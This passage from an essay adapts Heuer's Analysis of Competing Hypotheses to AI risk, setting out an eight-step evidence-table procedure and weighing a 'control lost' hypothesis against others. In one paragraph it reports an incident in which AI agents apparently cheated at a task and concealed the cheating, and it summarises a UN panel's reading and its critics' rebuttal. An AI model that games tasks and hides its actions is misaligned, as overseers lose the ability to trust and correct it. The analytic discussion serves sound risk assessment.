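The likelihoods are high under every hypothesis because the instruction invited the behaviour and researchers were looking for it. The likelihood ratio for control lost against control kept is between 0.9 (80/90) and 1.6 (95/60), so the finding might not favour control lost. Someone who reads it in a list of warning signs would probably give it more weight. The same behaviour without the instruction would be more diagnostic, and so would failures to correct it in later models.

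### A procedure for an AI evidence table

The following steps combine Heuer's advice with the repairs described earlier.

1. Write down the question, its deadline and the date on which you stopped collecting evidence.
2. State how much harm each hypothesis involves.
3. Enter a range of likelihoods in each cell, with a sentence of explanation.
4. Group rows that share a cause, and give each group one set of likelihoods.
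5. Ask people who disagree to fill in the table separately, and publish the cells where they differ.
6. List the rows you discarded and why.
7. State the priors apart from the evidence, and give the result for more than one prior.
8. Name what would change the ranking.

The seventh step has the best experimental support. In the trial with 50 analysts, the population shares alone gave more accurate answers than the analysts did, and few of the analysts using ACH took the shares into account. Heuer's chapter describes a similar experiment, in which people commonly trusted a pilot's identification of an attacking jet and ignored which country's jets were more common in the area. This support applies only partly to AI risk, because nobody has a count of past AI catastrophes to use as a prior. Calculating the results from priors and likelihoods also makes them add up to 100%, and adjusting the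 analysts' answers to do so greatly reduced their errors.

Experiments partly support the fifth step. Averages of several people's separate judgments were more accurate than individual judgments, although much of the gain came from cancelling out extreme answers. The recommendation to publish the cells where people differ is based on Heuer's argument that the matrix can show precisely where they disagree.

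The OpenAI incident illustrates what such a cell might contain. The UN panel thought the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but it was more concerned that training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, reject that reading. They argue that the agents had a fixed goal and no legitimate way to reach it, so people should have expected harmful shortcuts, and that the agents' written notes are only plausible text from which nobody should infer intentions. Both sides could fill in the cell where the row is the agents' attempt to hide their cheating and the column is "poor security, with no goals of the agents' own". The panel might enter 20% and its critics 80%. They could then discuss whether agents trained differently would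 hide cheating in the same poorly secured environment, which researchers could test by replaying the incident, as AISI did with Mythos 5.

For the third step, the experiment with NATO officers is good evidence that numbers are clearer than words, but not that they are more accurate. Teaching analysts to organise information brought their judgments closer to Bayes' theorem in one experiment, while breaking the theorem into parts did not help in another. Ranges can also be too narrow. Heuer cites experiments in which people gave ranges they thought had, for example, a 75% chance of containing the true figure, but the figure fell outside much more often than they expected. He attributes this to people starting from a best guess and adjusting it too little in each direction. An analyst could instead write down reasons for the lowest and highest values before choosing a best guess, though this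 remedy is untested.

In experiments, people have counted two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence. The fourth step is meant to prevent this mistake, but nobody seems to have tested whether grouping the rows does so. The case for grouping is mathematical, and it depends on the analyst noticing the common cause.

The remaining steps rest on argument. A deadline matters because the chance that an event will happen grows with the time allowed. Heuer gives the example of an event with a 5% chance of happening in the coming month and a 60% chance within a year. For AI, a steady risk of 1% a year from the end of 2026 would add up to 13% by the end of 2040. A list of discarded rows lets readers challenge the decision to discard them, for example by asking whether newer biology trials have found anything different from the one with novices.

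For the last step, the analyst can calculate how much evidence would reverse the ranking. The worried analyst puts normal technology at 42% and control lost at 28%, so one new item that favoured control lost by slightly more than 1.5 to 1 would put it first. The sceptic would need evidence that favoured it by 68 to 1. If both published these figures with their milestones, readers would know in advance that a modest finding should change the worried analyst's ranking but not the sceptic's.
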